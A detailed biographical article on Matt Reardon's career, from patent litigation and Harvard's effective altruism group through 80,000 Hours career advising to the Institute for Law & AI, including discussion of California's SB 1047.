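# Matt Reardon's career: from patent law to 80,000 Hours and the groups he has worked for since

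## Legal training, patent litigation and student organising at Harvard

Matt Reardon is an American lawyer who began as a patent litigator at the law firm Sidley Austin in Chicago and left to work on effective altruism, first as a career advisor and later as an organiser of programmes and groups. He first joined the advising team of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, and then moved to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which does and funds legal research on governing AI. He now runs the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), which coaches organisers of in-person groups. He founded NEST with Sarah Bluhm, as he announced in *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026).

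Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas and the movement of people who try to act on them. EA NYC, the movement's New York group, describes it as using evidence to work out how to help others the most with limited resources. In practice, people in the movement compare charities, careers and problems by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do.

Will MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours in 2011 to apply this thinking to careers. The name refers to the length of a working life, which is roughly 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years, according to an article on the University of Virginia's economics site. Its advice is free, and its advisors focus on AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk, according to a recent job advertisement on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the movement itself by helping student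 groups, backing a discussion site called the EA Forum, and running the large EA Global conferences. It also funds smaller conferences, called EAGx, that local volunteers organise under its name.

### Education and legal practice

Reardon double-majored in philosophy and economics at Northeastern Illinois University (NEIU), graduating in 2012, and finished his law degree at Harvard in 2018. *Pre-Law Alumni*, NEIU's list of graduates who went into law, gives both years. An American law degree normally takes three years, so he probably started at Harvard in 2015. What he did between the two degrees is undocumented.

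LawAI's staff biography, *Matt Reardon*, lists him at Sidley Austin before 80,000 Hours, and EA NYC's short biography lists three years in litigation, but neither gives dates for the job. If he went straight from Harvard into practice, he would have stopped practising around 2021.

A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Patent litigators represent owners who want to enforce that right, or companies accused of infringing it. One practitioner's biography, Patent Progress' *Matthew Rizzolo*, describes work ranging from investigation before a suit to trial and appeal, in the federal courts, at the International Trade Commission and before the patent office's own trial board.

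### The law school group

At Harvard, Reardon led the law school's EA student group, according to EA NYC. The group, HLS Effective Altruism, now says it is concerned with extreme poverty and existential risks from emerging technologies. Its main project in Reardon's time was asking students each year to pledge a share of their summer earnings to charity.

The pledge predated Reardon's involvement. The Harvard Law Record's *Harvard 2Ls Donate Over $10,000 to Charity in “2L Pledge”* describes the first round, in which over 10% of the class of 2016 signed up and gave an average of $387 each. In his second year, Reardon and the other three members of the group's executive board, Adam Savitt, Vivian Dong and Cullen O'Keefe, co-signed an op-ed in the same paper asking students for a longer commitment of at least 1% of their future income. They argued that a graduate who joined a large firm would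 earn 131 times the global median, so 1% of that salary, $1,800, would exceed what the median person lives on for a year. They wrote that the same sum could buy 720 mosquito nets or protect 3,600 children from parasitic worms for a year.

The group sought out students' objections through *Interactive Article*, an unsigned piece in the Harvard Law Record that asked readers either to pledge at once or to explain anonymously why they would not. The group told students who wanted to pay off their loans first that debt would become one regular bill among several, and that few graduates would let it rule out their other spending. It told those who felt they already gave through public interest work that even public interest salaries were about ten times the global average. It added that students going into such work had been overrepresented among past pledgers.

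A writer in the same newspaper made a tougher criticism, calling the pledge a symbolic gesture of penance. The worry was moral licensing, the tendency to feel excused from doing more good after doing a little. The group replied in another unsigned article, Harvard Law Record's *Indulge Us*, that the share of Harvard graduates taking jobs at firms had hardly changed in years. The pledge was therefore unlikely to be drawing anyone away from public interest law, and it redirected money that firms would have paid anyway. This is a decent answer about careers but a weaker one about giving, since a student who pledges 1% might otherwise have given more later. The group expressed a hope on that point but provided no follow-up data.

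The sums were small in any case. *Indulge Us* put the total pledged to the group's recommended charities, though not necessarily received, at about $14,458. The claimed benefits are also uncertain, because *Indulge Us* says this sum would deworm over 144,000 children, at about 10 cents a child, while the op-ed's figures work out at 50 cents. Neither unsigned article can be credited to Reardon personally.

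### EAGx Boston 2018

His best-documented early work is a one-day conference. At the beginning of 2018 Taymon Beal, an unofficial go-between for Boston's EA groups, called for volunteers to organise an EAGx in the city. Reardon led the resulting team, which included Beal, Rebecca Baron of Tufts, Juan Gil of MIT and two Harvard College students, Vanessa Ruales and Jen Eason. *EAGx Boston 2018 Postmortem*, the team's account, which Reardon posted on the EA Forum months after the conference, is unusually frank about mistakes and won a forum prize.

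The team had about three months to plan the conference, from late January to Saturday, April 21. CEA advises organisers to secure a venue many months ahead. The rooms the team could get early, on Harvard's campus, were unattractive and cost around $1,000, so it held out for a venue with no reservation fee and eventually got the Tang Center at MIT's business school, which was also the best-looking option. The space was on the third floor of a building surrounded by one-way streets, a highway and construction work, and many attendees had trouble finding it.

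The bigger problem was that the venue held only 144 people. Tickets went on sale four weeks before the event, at $25, or $15 for early buyers, and sold out very quickly with hardly any advertising. The organisers had expected mainly students, but professionals who had heard about the event through CEA came in larger numbers. The organisers advised their successors to plan for 200 or more people and to worry less about fees than about size and location.

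Recruiting speakers took much of the three months. The team worked from a CEA database, kept mostly to people in the region, and scored candidates from 1 to 4. It left no more than 10 to 12 invitations open at once, so that many acceptances together would not overfill the programme or tilt it towards one subject. The organisers dropped their plan for a theme for the day because speakers were going to present what they had already prepared. They varied the format somewhat, with an interview, two workshops and an "anti-debate" whose rules they largely improvised.

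One of the organisers wrote in a comment under the postmortem that attendees liked the content overall, though some questioned how much of it concerned animal welfare. The organiser said that balance was unplanned and depended on who was available. The team kept its notes on individual talks private because most speakers were invited guests, so there are no ratings to check the organiser's overall account against.

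Food drew more intense feedback than anything else. One person handled it alone, miscalculated from the order for the 2016 conference, and bought far too little lunch. Breakfast had too many bagels, 320 or about two per guest, and guests complained that there was little besides carbohydrates. The organisers made the afternoon snack themselves from groceries and regretted it. They concluded that their reluctance to spend money had hurt them most on food and was probably their biggest mistake.

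The accounts bear them out:

| Income | Amount | Costs | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private donation | $2,000.00 | Food | $1,551.91 |
| Ticket sales | $1,915.00 | Audiovisual | $780.00 |
| Grant from an MIT fund | $500.00 | Speaker travel | $669.91 |
| CEA reimbursements | $370.91 | Payment processing fees | $192.44 |
| | | Lanyards and posters | $187.44 |
| **Total** | **$4,785.91** | **Total** | **$3,381.70** |

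The surplus was $1,404.21. Food for the whole day cost about $10.80 per place, and the team could have spent nearly twice as much on it and still broken even. The true surplus may have been larger, because MIT had not billed the team for the audiovisual work by January 2019.

The organisers could not have planned on the $2,000, which an attendee none of them knew had entered in the ticketing system's pay-what-you-want box. Without it, the conference would have run about $600 short. But CEA had promised to cover any expenses, so the event could have survived a shortfall, and it is hard to see what the saving was for.

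The timetable was also too tight. Guests had one 15-minute break, two 25-minute breaks and 50 minutes for lunch, and they wanted more time. The day never ran more than ten minutes late, but only because the organisers kept directing people back to their seats. The organisers later doubted that this was a good use of their authority, since conversations between attendees may have been worth more than the presentations.

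The conference may have mattered more for the people who planned it than for those who attended. In a review of the Boston community's year, Baron and Beal wrote that a collection of largely separate groups became a network in 2018, "largely due to the planning process" for EAGx. Harvard had not helped organise the 2016 conference, so this was the first project its groups had shared with MIT's. Many of the organisers were also leaders in their own groups, and they kept coordinating after months of working together. Members began attending each other's events, and Harvard and MIT took turns hosting a monthly social.

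Baron and Beal were both on the organising team, and Gil also contributed to the review, so participants were judging the value of their own work. They also mention other events that would have helped produce the same result. Some group leaders had already met in December 2017, and in November 2018 CEA paid for a retreat where leaders who barely knew each other could plan together. Still, the planning could plausibly have had the effect they describe, and the changes they list are concrete. It seems reasonable to credit the planning with a real share of the result, and Reardon, as leader of the team, with some of that share. Baron and Beal also mention an AI safety reading group at Harvard Law School that year, but they do not name its organiser, and nothing connects it to Reardon in particular.

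### The public defender calculation

Reardon then joined the kind of firm that the pledge campaign had in mind. Harvard law students had been arguing about the ethics of working at such firms since before he arrived. In 2014 Bill Barlow argued in the student newspaper that a graduate who joined a corporate firm and gave away 25% of the income would do more good than one who went into government, academia or public interest work. Taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay is known as earning to give. *Saving the World Through Simple Mathematics*, published in the Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review, noted at the time that Barlow's case rested on large firms paying three to four times as much as public interest employers.

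Two critics, Sima Atri and Elie Mystal, replied that almost no associate would give that much. Atri added that corporate lawyers do harm through their work, for instance by defending banks that made predatory loans. A forum post called *Lawyering to Give* sided with Barlow on the first point. By his figures, the donor would keep $75,000 out of $100,000, while a public interest lawyer would start at $33,000, so anyone who considers the public interest salary liveable can hardly call the donor's sacrifice impossible. The post conceded that the effects of corporate work are mixed, but argued that its average harm would have to be enormous to cancel out the roughly ten lives each donor would save per year.

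Reardon made his own version of the argument in 2024, after he had left the law. Posting on the EA Forum as Mjreard, he wrote that earning to give can "strictly dominate some other options". His example was a fourth- or fifth-year associate at a large firm, who could fund two fully paid public defenders (state-paid lawyers for people who cannot afford one) with about 25–30% of their salary.

An associate would have to earn 6.7 to 8 times as much as a public defender to fund two defenders by giving away 25–30% of their salary. The Flaw's *In Search of Sunlight* gives starting pay of $60,000 to $70,000 in public interest law and $200,000 at large firms, a ratio of about three. On those numbers, a new associate who gave away 30% could fund at most one defender.

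Reardon was talking about associates with several years behind them, and pay at large firms rises steeply. But an associate giving 30% would need to earn $400,000 to pay two defenders $60,000 each, and one giving 25% would need $560,000 to pay them $70,000 each. The claim therefore requires pay to at least double within four or five years, even before counting defenders' benefits and payroll taxes, which "fully paid" ought to include. Starting pay in public interest law is also only a proxy for what defenders earn. Harvard Law School's *Public Interest Compensation Information* refers students to a salary survey by NALP, an association for legal careers, that covers public defender offices separately. Reardon's figure might just be reachable with generous bonuses and junior defenders, but an estimate of one defender, or somewhat more than one, seems safer.

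If a donor can pay for only one defender, donating is no longer obviously better than becoming a defender, and "strictly dominate" was too strong even if the donor could pay for two. Another commenter objected that a very talented and dedicated defender might achieve more than the two or three extra defenders a donor could pay for. Given that objection and Atri's point about harm, the comparison works better for someone who would be an ordinary defender and whose work at the firm is fairly harmless.

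In the same comment, Reardon wrote that better options than the associate's route exist and are "just harder to carve out and evaluate". He suggested entrepreneurship as one of them, arguing that people who want to do good are often too modest to start things and prefer to join those already doing the work. He thought wealthy people and foundations would pay for good new projects if more people proposed them.

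## One-on-one advising at 80,000 Hours

Reardon joined 80,000 Hours around autumn 2021. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in early October 2024, shortly before he left, he agreed that he had been there for three years. He worked in London for its one-on-one service, in which an advisor prepares for, holds and follows up on a call about one person's career.

Calls were the core of Reardon's job, but he also had other duties. When the team took questions on the EA Forum in September 2023, Abigail Hoskin's post *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* introduced him as a lawyer who could discuss law, government and policy, and who also worked on marketing and improving the service. By May 2024, his forum profile, under the name Mjreard, listed calls, finding potential advisees, reviewing applications and public speaking. LawAI's biography gives his title as product manager and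 describes him as responsible for the service's "growth and quality".

### How an advising case works

Applicants first fill in a form that takes about ten minutes. The team cut it to a single substantive question in 2023, and a later version has two, about which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and which careers they are considering. Staff then decide whom to invite. According to 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, an AI system has more recently helped them, and some of its decisions take effect without a person checking them.

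Successful applicants choose an advisor, book a time and send some extra information, which the advisor reads beforehand. On the video call, they compare problems to work on, go through the options and settle on next steps. Afterwards, the advisor writes notes, looks into questions that came up, introduces the advisee to experts or employers, and answers emails. The team may also recommend the advisee to organisations that are hiring. Most people get one call, but some come back when their situation changes.

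Reardon estimated that all this took an average of 2.25 hours of focused work per advisee. He said people were often surprised that a full-time advisor held only about 400 calls a year, when five a day would make about 1,300. At 2.25 hours each, 1,300 calls would take 2,925 hours, far more than the 2,000-hour working year on which the organisation's name is based. The 400 calls took about 900 hours, or 45% of that year. Advisors spent the rest on following the news and the job market, learning about unfamiliar fields, marketing, assessing the service's impact, and maintaining the systems that kept the average at 2.25 hours.

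The estimate was rough, but it seems about right for the direct work on a case. Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that held similar calls for people who want to help animals, spent about two hours on each additional advisee. The total time per call is higher. Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of The Introductory EA Program and 80,000 Hours’ 1-on-1 program*, estimated that running the service in 2022 took about nine hours per quality-adjusted call (0.109 calls per hour). Dividing an advisor's whole year by 400 calls gives five hours per call, not counting the time of managers and support staff.

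### Who should apply

Reardon wanted people to apply readily. He wrote that openness to working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, was the service's top priority but not a strict requirement. Applicants did not have to identify with effective altruism either, as long as they wanted to do good and cared about how much good they did. He thought applying was worth the ten minutes for anyone who had found some of the organisation's material interesting and was unsure about their long-run career.

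A reader in the 2023 question session had heard that the calls "just tell everyone to go into AI safety". The team had no figures on how often it recommended each path, but replied that advisors would discuss something else with anyone who was not excited by AI or did not seem a good fit. In answer to another question in the session, the team acknowledged that it was more likely to point people towards AI safety than away from it.

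Getting a call became much harder while Reardon was there. 80,000 Hours (2025), in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, published these figures, from which the fourth column follows:

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
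| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Applications more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2024, while calls rose by less than 60%. In 2024 calls fell even though applications grew by 19%. According to the review, the team had raised its bar for accepting people, which cut calls by about 20%, and staffing was the main bottleneck to the service's growth.

The longer odds make "when in doubt, apply" slightly less safe advice. The form is quick, but rejection can hurt. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, a discussion that followed the organisation's turn towards AI in 2025, the head of advising said they had once been turned down for a call, and that rejections of various kinds had sometimes taken all the momentum out of their job search. The head of advising still thought most interested people should apply, provided rejection did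 not worry them too much.

### The advice he gave

When asked in 2023 for his most common and widely applicable advice, Reardon said people should be clear about their ultimate goals. When he asked callers why they wanted to do something, their answer would not be something they fundamentally cared about. When he asked why again, they had little or no answer. He thought people needed some idea of their goal to tell afterwards whether they had decided well.

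He also warned against fixating on immediate impact. He wrote that people are drawn to whatever sounds ambitious for the problems of the moment, even when they are badly placed to help, and may lose better opportunities later. In a later comment, Mjreard wrote that the bar for contributing to a problem is low, even though the bar for being hired to work on it is high. He argued that someone who thinks AI risk is the most important problem should therefore try to contribute more, whether or not anyone offers them a job.

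This advice is useful to someone who has just had a string of rejections. It is less complete for someone who needs a salary, because they have to fit unpaid contributions around a job, and it doesn't say what that job should be. Reardon's answer for most people was earning to give.

He put this most strongly in December 2024, around the time he left. *Be the First Person to Take the Better Career Pledge!* (ElliotJDavies, Tabasco-Wierzba et al., 2024) had invited people to promise publicly to use their careers to do as much good as they could. Reardon worried that such a pledge would add to the excessive praise for direct work, which means working on a problem oneself instead of funding others. He thought earning to give was the right main route to impact for most people then in effective altruism. He argued that some who failed to get direct work felt unvalued and left the movement, while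 others stretched their idea of a high-impact organisation to include whichever one had hired them. In his view, many of them could have done more good by taking an ordinary job and donating to the best existing organisations.

In the same comment, he said his own job was to find people for direct work. He explained that the money committed to effective altruism is tiny compared with the world's problems, so it takes exceptional talent to do more good by using that money than by adding to it. He thought finding people with that talent was critical, but that most people didn't have it.

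Two months earlier, he had said on the podcast that very ambitious and serious people were an exception, for whom direct work "kind of strictly dominates earning to give". He had used nearly the same phrase in the other direction about law firm associates and public defenders. His example was GiveWell, which researches the most cost-effective charities. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, built it so well that a major donor backed them, which led to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Reardon thought they could have spent their whole careers at the investment firm Bridgewater without giving away a meaningful fraction as much. He added that this advice had "quite a high bar" and that he was unsure he met it himself.

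The two positions are compatible if an advisor can tell the groups apart, but GiveWell is a poor guide to that because it is one of the movement's greatest successes, and the comparison leaves out founders whose projects failed. In an earlier comment, he had also told someone who wanted to communicate EA ideas that doing it well would matter far more than their personal donations unless they were very wealthy. That person may have been an exception too, but the more exceptions he made, the less useful the general rule would have been.

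Mikolaj Kniejski, who had helped launch an organisation in Denmark that raises money for effective charities, disagreed with Reardon about how much talent direct work requires. Kniejski wrote that several such organisations had started recently and that funders seemed to be looking for new projects more than new money. Kniejski had found the bar for direct work much lower than expected, and blamed this false impression partly on comments like Reardon's. Kniejski asked for data showing that praise for direct work drives people away, which Reardon's comment had not included. If good projects do find funding easily, an extra donor is worth less than Reardon supposed, and more people should at least try direct work before settling for donations.

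### The referral programme

Reardon's most contested project was an attempt to find more talented people to advise through referrals from people who knew them. He announced it on the forum in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *80k will sponsor conference trips for 10 people who refer others*. Anyone could generate a personal link to the application form and send it to friends, colleagues or students. A referral counted if the team invited the applicant to a call, the applicant attended, and the team had not spoken to them before.

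Ten people would each win up to $5,000 towards attending a professional conference. Three of the prizes would go to the people with the most successful referrals. A lottery among everyone else with at least two successful referrals would decide the other seven, with better odds for those who had referred more people. The closing date was October 6, 2024.

Readers wondered why the prize was not money. Reardon answered that he wanted every activity to relate clearly to the organisation's charitable purpose, and that cash might look bad or tempt people to game the rules. He conceded that the "lackluster reception" so far was good evidence against his worries about appearances and gaming. Another reader had ignored the offer because a "chance of a trip" usually means a very small chance. Reardon put the odds at about 50% for someone with two successful referrals and over 80% for someone with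 five.

He soon widened the prize into a general career grant. According to the 80,000 Hours sign-up page, winners could spend it on courses or even degree tuition, or give it to someone else. With about a month left, only 11 people had made two successful referrals, so nearly everyone who qualified was going to win.

One commenter on the 80,000 Hours update, who had found the advisors helpful, wrote that the programme reminded them of the excesses of effective altruism before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. The commenter thought the programme offered a lot of money for something easy and of doubtful value, and asked to see the calculation behind it.

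Reardon started his calculation with a job paying $100,000. Hiring managers often say their best candidate is 25% better than the next, he wrote, so putting the best person in the job is worth about $25,000 a year. One plan change, a career change that advising helped cause, would therefore repay half of the programme's $50,000 cost in a year. He thought the true value might be higher, because funders would often give up donations worth several times a good employee's salary to keep that person in the job. In that case, one year's work might repay the full $50,000.

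The calculation assumes that the person referred is the best candidate and would not have got the role otherwise. Reardon acknowledged that advising deserved only part of the credit, since other things also influenced the person, but he pointed out that careers last for 20 years or more after a change. The first point greatly lowers the estimated value of advising, and the second greatly raises it. If advising deserves a fifth of the credit, each change is worth $5,000 a year. The programme then needs ten changes if the advantage lasts one year, two if it lasts five, and one if it lasts ten.

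How likely that was depends on the number of calls. Reardon said the programme was near its worst case, with ten qualifying referrers and two calls each, and that its cost per call was within about seven times the average. $50,000 over 20 calls is $2,500 per call, which implies that an average call cost roughly $360. That is believable, since 400 calls at $360 would come to about $144,000 a year for a full-time advisor. He hoped to bring the multiple down to two or three within the month, which would have required between 47 and 70 calls in total.

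The reply shows only that the programme could have been worth its cost, even with just 20 calls, if one of them had put an unusually good person into an important job for a decade. It gives no estimate of how often calls lead to such a change, and without one nobody can tell whether 20 calls were likely to produce any.

The design was part of the problem because Reardon had guaranteed ten winners, which fixed the cost however few people responded. A set payment for each successful referral would have limited the loss. He took responsibility for the shortfall, writing that he had "substantially overestimated" his ability to get the programme into people's minds.

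The commenter thanked him for his candour but still doubted that the grants encouraged referrals, that the people referred were promising or would change careers, and that the winners would spend the money well. The commenter reasoned that keen members of the movement would already have applied, and that people who had never heard of the service would probably not get a call. The remaining people, who had heard of the free service but passed it up, seemed unlikely to gain much from it.

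Reardon replied that only about a third of attendees at EA Global and EAGx conferences had ever applied for advising, and that many others had heard of it once and forgotten. He also said the service made the most difference to moderately engaged people, who had done some reading but knew only one or two others in the movement. This was his best point in the exchange, because people who need a nudge might not otherwise have had a call. Another commenter then asked how many of the referred people would have applied later anyway, and he did not answer.

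As for whether it was excessive, $50,000 was less than 2% of the roughly $3 million that 80,000 Hours spent on marketing in 2024. In 2025 the organisation cut back its advertisements and YouTube sponsorships because it decided they were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. Referrals from people who knew the applicant were a sensible alternative to try, though the doubts about this version were fair.

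### Whether the calls change careers

The best evidence on calls like Reardon's comes from a randomised trial that Animal Advocacy Careers ran before or shortly after he joined 80,000 Hours. Its calls lasted about an hour and were similar in style. It randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants to invite to a call and sent the others an apology. Of those invited, 62 had a call. Six months after they applied, it asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of progress.

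The group invited to calls did better on average on most measures, although attitudes barely differed and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant. The organisation also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they had applied, and those results looked promising too.

The main weakness is that more of the control group failed to complete the second survey. If the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, the two groups were no longer comparable, and the calls might not explain a difference between them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. David Reinstein, who had commented on drafts of the study, doubted that anyone could be confident the calls had an effect at all. He thought more highly of the LinkedIn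 comparison, which does not depend on who answers a survey, and suggested repeating it with raters who did not know which group each person was in.

Animal Advocacy Careers also had the impression, backed by some internal analysis, that calls most helped people who were keen and already taking steps but did not yet know much about effective altruism. That fits what Reardon said about moderately engaged people. The study was small, and its applicants wanted to help animals, so it is only a rough guide to calls about AI policy or biosecurity.

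80,000 Hours' own figures are larger but have no control group. It reports on its advising page that 95% of advisees would recommend the service and that 76% changed their plans to something with a higher impact. Among one advisor's callers in 2023, 97% rated the call at least somewhat useful and 75% gave it a six or seven out of seven. Advisees evidently like the calls, but they judge for themselves whether their new plan is better, and many were already considering a change when they applied.

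80,000 Hours' *How do you decide who to advise?* describes an annual review in which staff contacted people who seemed to have made significant plan changes, and kept checking on the most important cases for years. These checks can show whether a change lasted, but to estimate a call's counterfactual impact, staff must still judge what the person would have done without it.

Matt Beard, a former legislative staffer in Canada who became an 80,000 Hours advisor, wrote on the forum that Reardon might have made more counterfactual difference to Beard's life than anyone else. This is strong testimony, since Beard understands the term "counterfactual", and some of the value of advising may well come from a few cases like this. But it is only one case, and Beard did not say whether Reardon influenced him through an advising call.

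### Actually After Hours

In 2024 Reardon also started an unscripted video podcast, *Actually After Hours*, an idea from the team's 2023 retreat. He and a few colleagues talked with a guest, usually late at night and outside their paid hours. The subjects of an 80,000 Hours episode with Julian Hazell included the British recession, religion, and whether amateur swordfighters deserve the vote.

Reardon thought that online discussion of effective altruism was too gloomy and self-reproachful, and that it misrepresented the people he knew in person. He wanted to show that they could be funny and optimistic as well as serious, and to feature useful contributors who were neither leaders nor deep experts. Advising gave him another reason. He said that a single podcast episode rarely moved anyone into a field, but that people who listened to many episodes on different subjects often went on to do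 good work. Shorter, lighter episodes might get more people listening regularly. It could equally be that committed people listen to more podcasts, in which case extra listening would change little.

When he asked for feedback after three episodes, some listeners said they had loved the show from the start, but several could not tell what they were supposed to get out of the first two. One compared them to overhearing a random conversation at a party, and another regretted that a guest with useful views had spent the time on quizzes and favourite beans. Others found the sound hard to follow. The third episode, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, was better received because it dealt with careers and the reasoning behind the advising service. Patel pressed the hosts on why they did not concentrate entirely on the few people likely to achieve the most. One listener who liked the episode said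 this was hard to hear because they had tried to be more ambitious and felt bad about not yet succeeding.

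## The move to the Institute for Law & AI

Reardon announced his departure in October 2024, while recording his last episode of *Actually After Hours* at 80,000 Hours. He told his co-hosts, Arden Koehler and Conor Barnes, that he was going to run the programmes team at LawAI. When Barnes asked whether he was "stoked", he said that he wasn't, but that he endorsed the new role, which was as close to excitement as he ever got.

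### Why he left

He moved mainly because he wanted to take on a bigger challenge and visibly succeed at it, which he thought would lead people to trust him with larger projects. He said this resembled the advice he gave most often, which was that people with good values and judgement should build concrete things that show what their ideas are worth, because these attract funders and collaborators. He also thought that people worried about AI needed a similar record before society would let them influence its laws.

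He also admitted to a less flattering reason. He felt he had stopped growing at 80,000 Hours and mostly blamed himself. Early on, he had let a disagreement with his manager about the vision for the advising service upset him, instead of concentrating on what they could do together. A colleague who had joined a year after him seemed to be heading for a leadership position, and he was not. He wanted to apply what he had learned somewhere without that history.

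He had learned that new employees should put their own ideas aside for a year or 18 months and try to make their manager's plans succeed. The manager decides whom to back, and objections carry more weight from someone who has delivered results. He worried that people who defer every day may end up adopting all their boss's views, so he suggested they spend a day each month or quarter writing down how they would do things themselves. Koehler thought it better to develop such ideas with the manager. Barnes thought the advice suited people hired to carry out plans more than people hired to make them. Reardon's job had included improving the service, so his advice might not have suited his own case.

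Koehler also questioned the habit of changing jobs to grow, since each move means another hiring round and months of training for an employer. Reardon agreed that his departure was a real loss, because he remembered what the team had tried before and nobody could write all of that down. He proposed that 80,000 Hours find more new people, so that important organisations would not have to keep hiring from each other. This might help the movement as a whole, but it does not answer the objection in his own case.

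He thought people should look for the place where they would be most useful to everyone working on a problem, which would not always be a bigger job, and he was unsure he had found his. He called his track record mixed and argued that this was a reason to aim high despite the risk of failure. The argument works if failure would do little harm and success would be very valuable. He thought the worst outcome was that he would wish he had kept giving solid advice to good people. That is fairly mild for him, but he did not count what LawAI would lose if he failed.

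### The job at LawAI

LawAI does legal research, advises governments and companies, and brings new people into the field through fellowships and events. It has three research teams. One works on American law and another on EU law, especially the rules for general-purpose AI models. The third, Legal Frontiers, develops longer-range proposals such as "law-following AI", meaning AI agents built to refuse illegal actions. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and spent $5.1 million. Cullen O'Keefe, its director of research, had served on the board of the Harvard student group with Reardon.

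Reardon expected to be LawAI's in-house equivalent of 80,000 Hours. He would work out which lawyers and law students the organisation should reach, what they needed to know, and how to get them to do useful work. He would educate them through talks and conferences, and recruit paid research fellows, some of whom LawAI might later hire. His title was program manager, and LawAI listed outreach to other organisations among his duties.

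He had been out of the law for more than three years and felt he had lost touch with its vocabulary and status games. He hoped this would be good for him. At his law firm he had been humble because the people around him knew more. At 80,000 Hours he had been a self-described curmudgeon who thought he understood the organisation's purpose better than his colleagues did. He expected to be humble about law at LawAI but confident about impact.

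The main programme in 2025 was the summer research fellowship, in which fellows work with a mentor on a legal question about AI. The American track was remote and lasted at least eight weeks, with a week together in Washington, according to LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2025*. In the announcement, LawAI encouraged people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway, much as Reardon had done for advising.

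The programme received 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the 638 that LawAI received in all of 2024, before it had a winter fellowship. The other 1,118 applications LawAI received in 2025 were presumably for its first winter fellowship, which began in early 2026.

These figures measure interest in the fellowships more than their results. LawAI does not give the number of fellows, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Fellows on the EU track gave an average score of 9.6 for how likely they were to recommend the programme. Julius Hattingh, a 2025 fellow, was "quite confident" that the fellowship had changed the course of their career. One former summer fellow was due to join the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and others have become researchers at LawAI. But LawAI chose which alumni and comments to feature, and some of those alumni may have been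 fellows before Reardon arrived.

LawAI also launched three annual events in 2025, which together drew more than 200 participants. The longest was the Summer Institute on Law and AI, a five-day gathering in Virginia whose speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The others were a two-day workshop on law-following AI at a Cambridge college and a four-day forum on EU law.

Reardon oversaw the fellowships and recruiting, so he probably deserves some credit for the growth in applications. It is hard to say how much, because public interest in AI law was also rising and LawAI was expanding. His forum profile, under the username Mjreard, described him as "building out" the fellowships and educational programmes for lawyers, but no public source distinguishes his work from his colleagues'.

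He stayed for about a year at most. On November 10, 2025, Georgia Tech's notice for his talk, *AI and the Law With Matt Reardon* (2025), said he "was" a program manager at LawAI. The exact date he left and his reasons do not appear to be public. The talk was about export controls, followed by questions on careers in technology policy, so he was still doing some of the same work. LawAI planned to hire a director of programs in 2026.

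### What lawyers add to AI governance

Koehler asked him what sort of legal research is useful for governing AI. Reardon answered that other researchers work out roughly what society should do, for instance that developers should take certain precautions once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Lawyers then ask how an opponent would interpret and challenge the proposal's wording, given other existing law, and revise it until the rule is likely to produce the result its supporters wanted.

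Suppose a proposed rule barred companies from releasing any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A company could argue that its model does not "help" because the same facts are in a library. It could test the model with safeguards on and report that the model refused every request, even if users could easily remove those safeguards. If someone else retrained the model slightly and released the new version, the company could say that the model was no longer its own.

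SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Reardon discussed in the same episode, had wording for each of these problems. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", but excluded those that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It required developers to describe how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It also covered "derivatives" of a model, such as unmodified copies and some retrained ones.

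The definition of a derivative shows how hard this work is. It includes a copy that someone has retrained with up to a set amount of computing power, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a copy that someone retrained for $50,000. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that, and a court might have decided that the $10 million referred to the cost of the maximum computing power, not the amount actually spent. But a developer facing a claim over a cheaply altered copy could have argued that the definition didn't cover it. Reardon was describing the work of finding such arguments before a bill passes.

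A precise legal test can also measure the wrong thing. An early version of the bill, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and had a second test based on what one could "reasonably" expect of a model. The final version dropped the second test and required both the 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Companies can check both numbers in advance, but the numbers measure a model's size rather than its danger.

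### SB 1047 and the weight of a failed bill

Developers above those thresholds would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, shortly before the podcast recording.

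Reardon read the bill as clarifying an existing legal principle, that people who cause harm should compensate their victims. He thought the clarification mattered because technology companies were used to Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. As he understood it, legislators had decided platforms were valuable enough to deserve this protection, and companies now assumed AI developers would get it too. He thought it was unclear whether AI was similar enough to platforms, and he admitted that he did not know Section 230's wording or scope.

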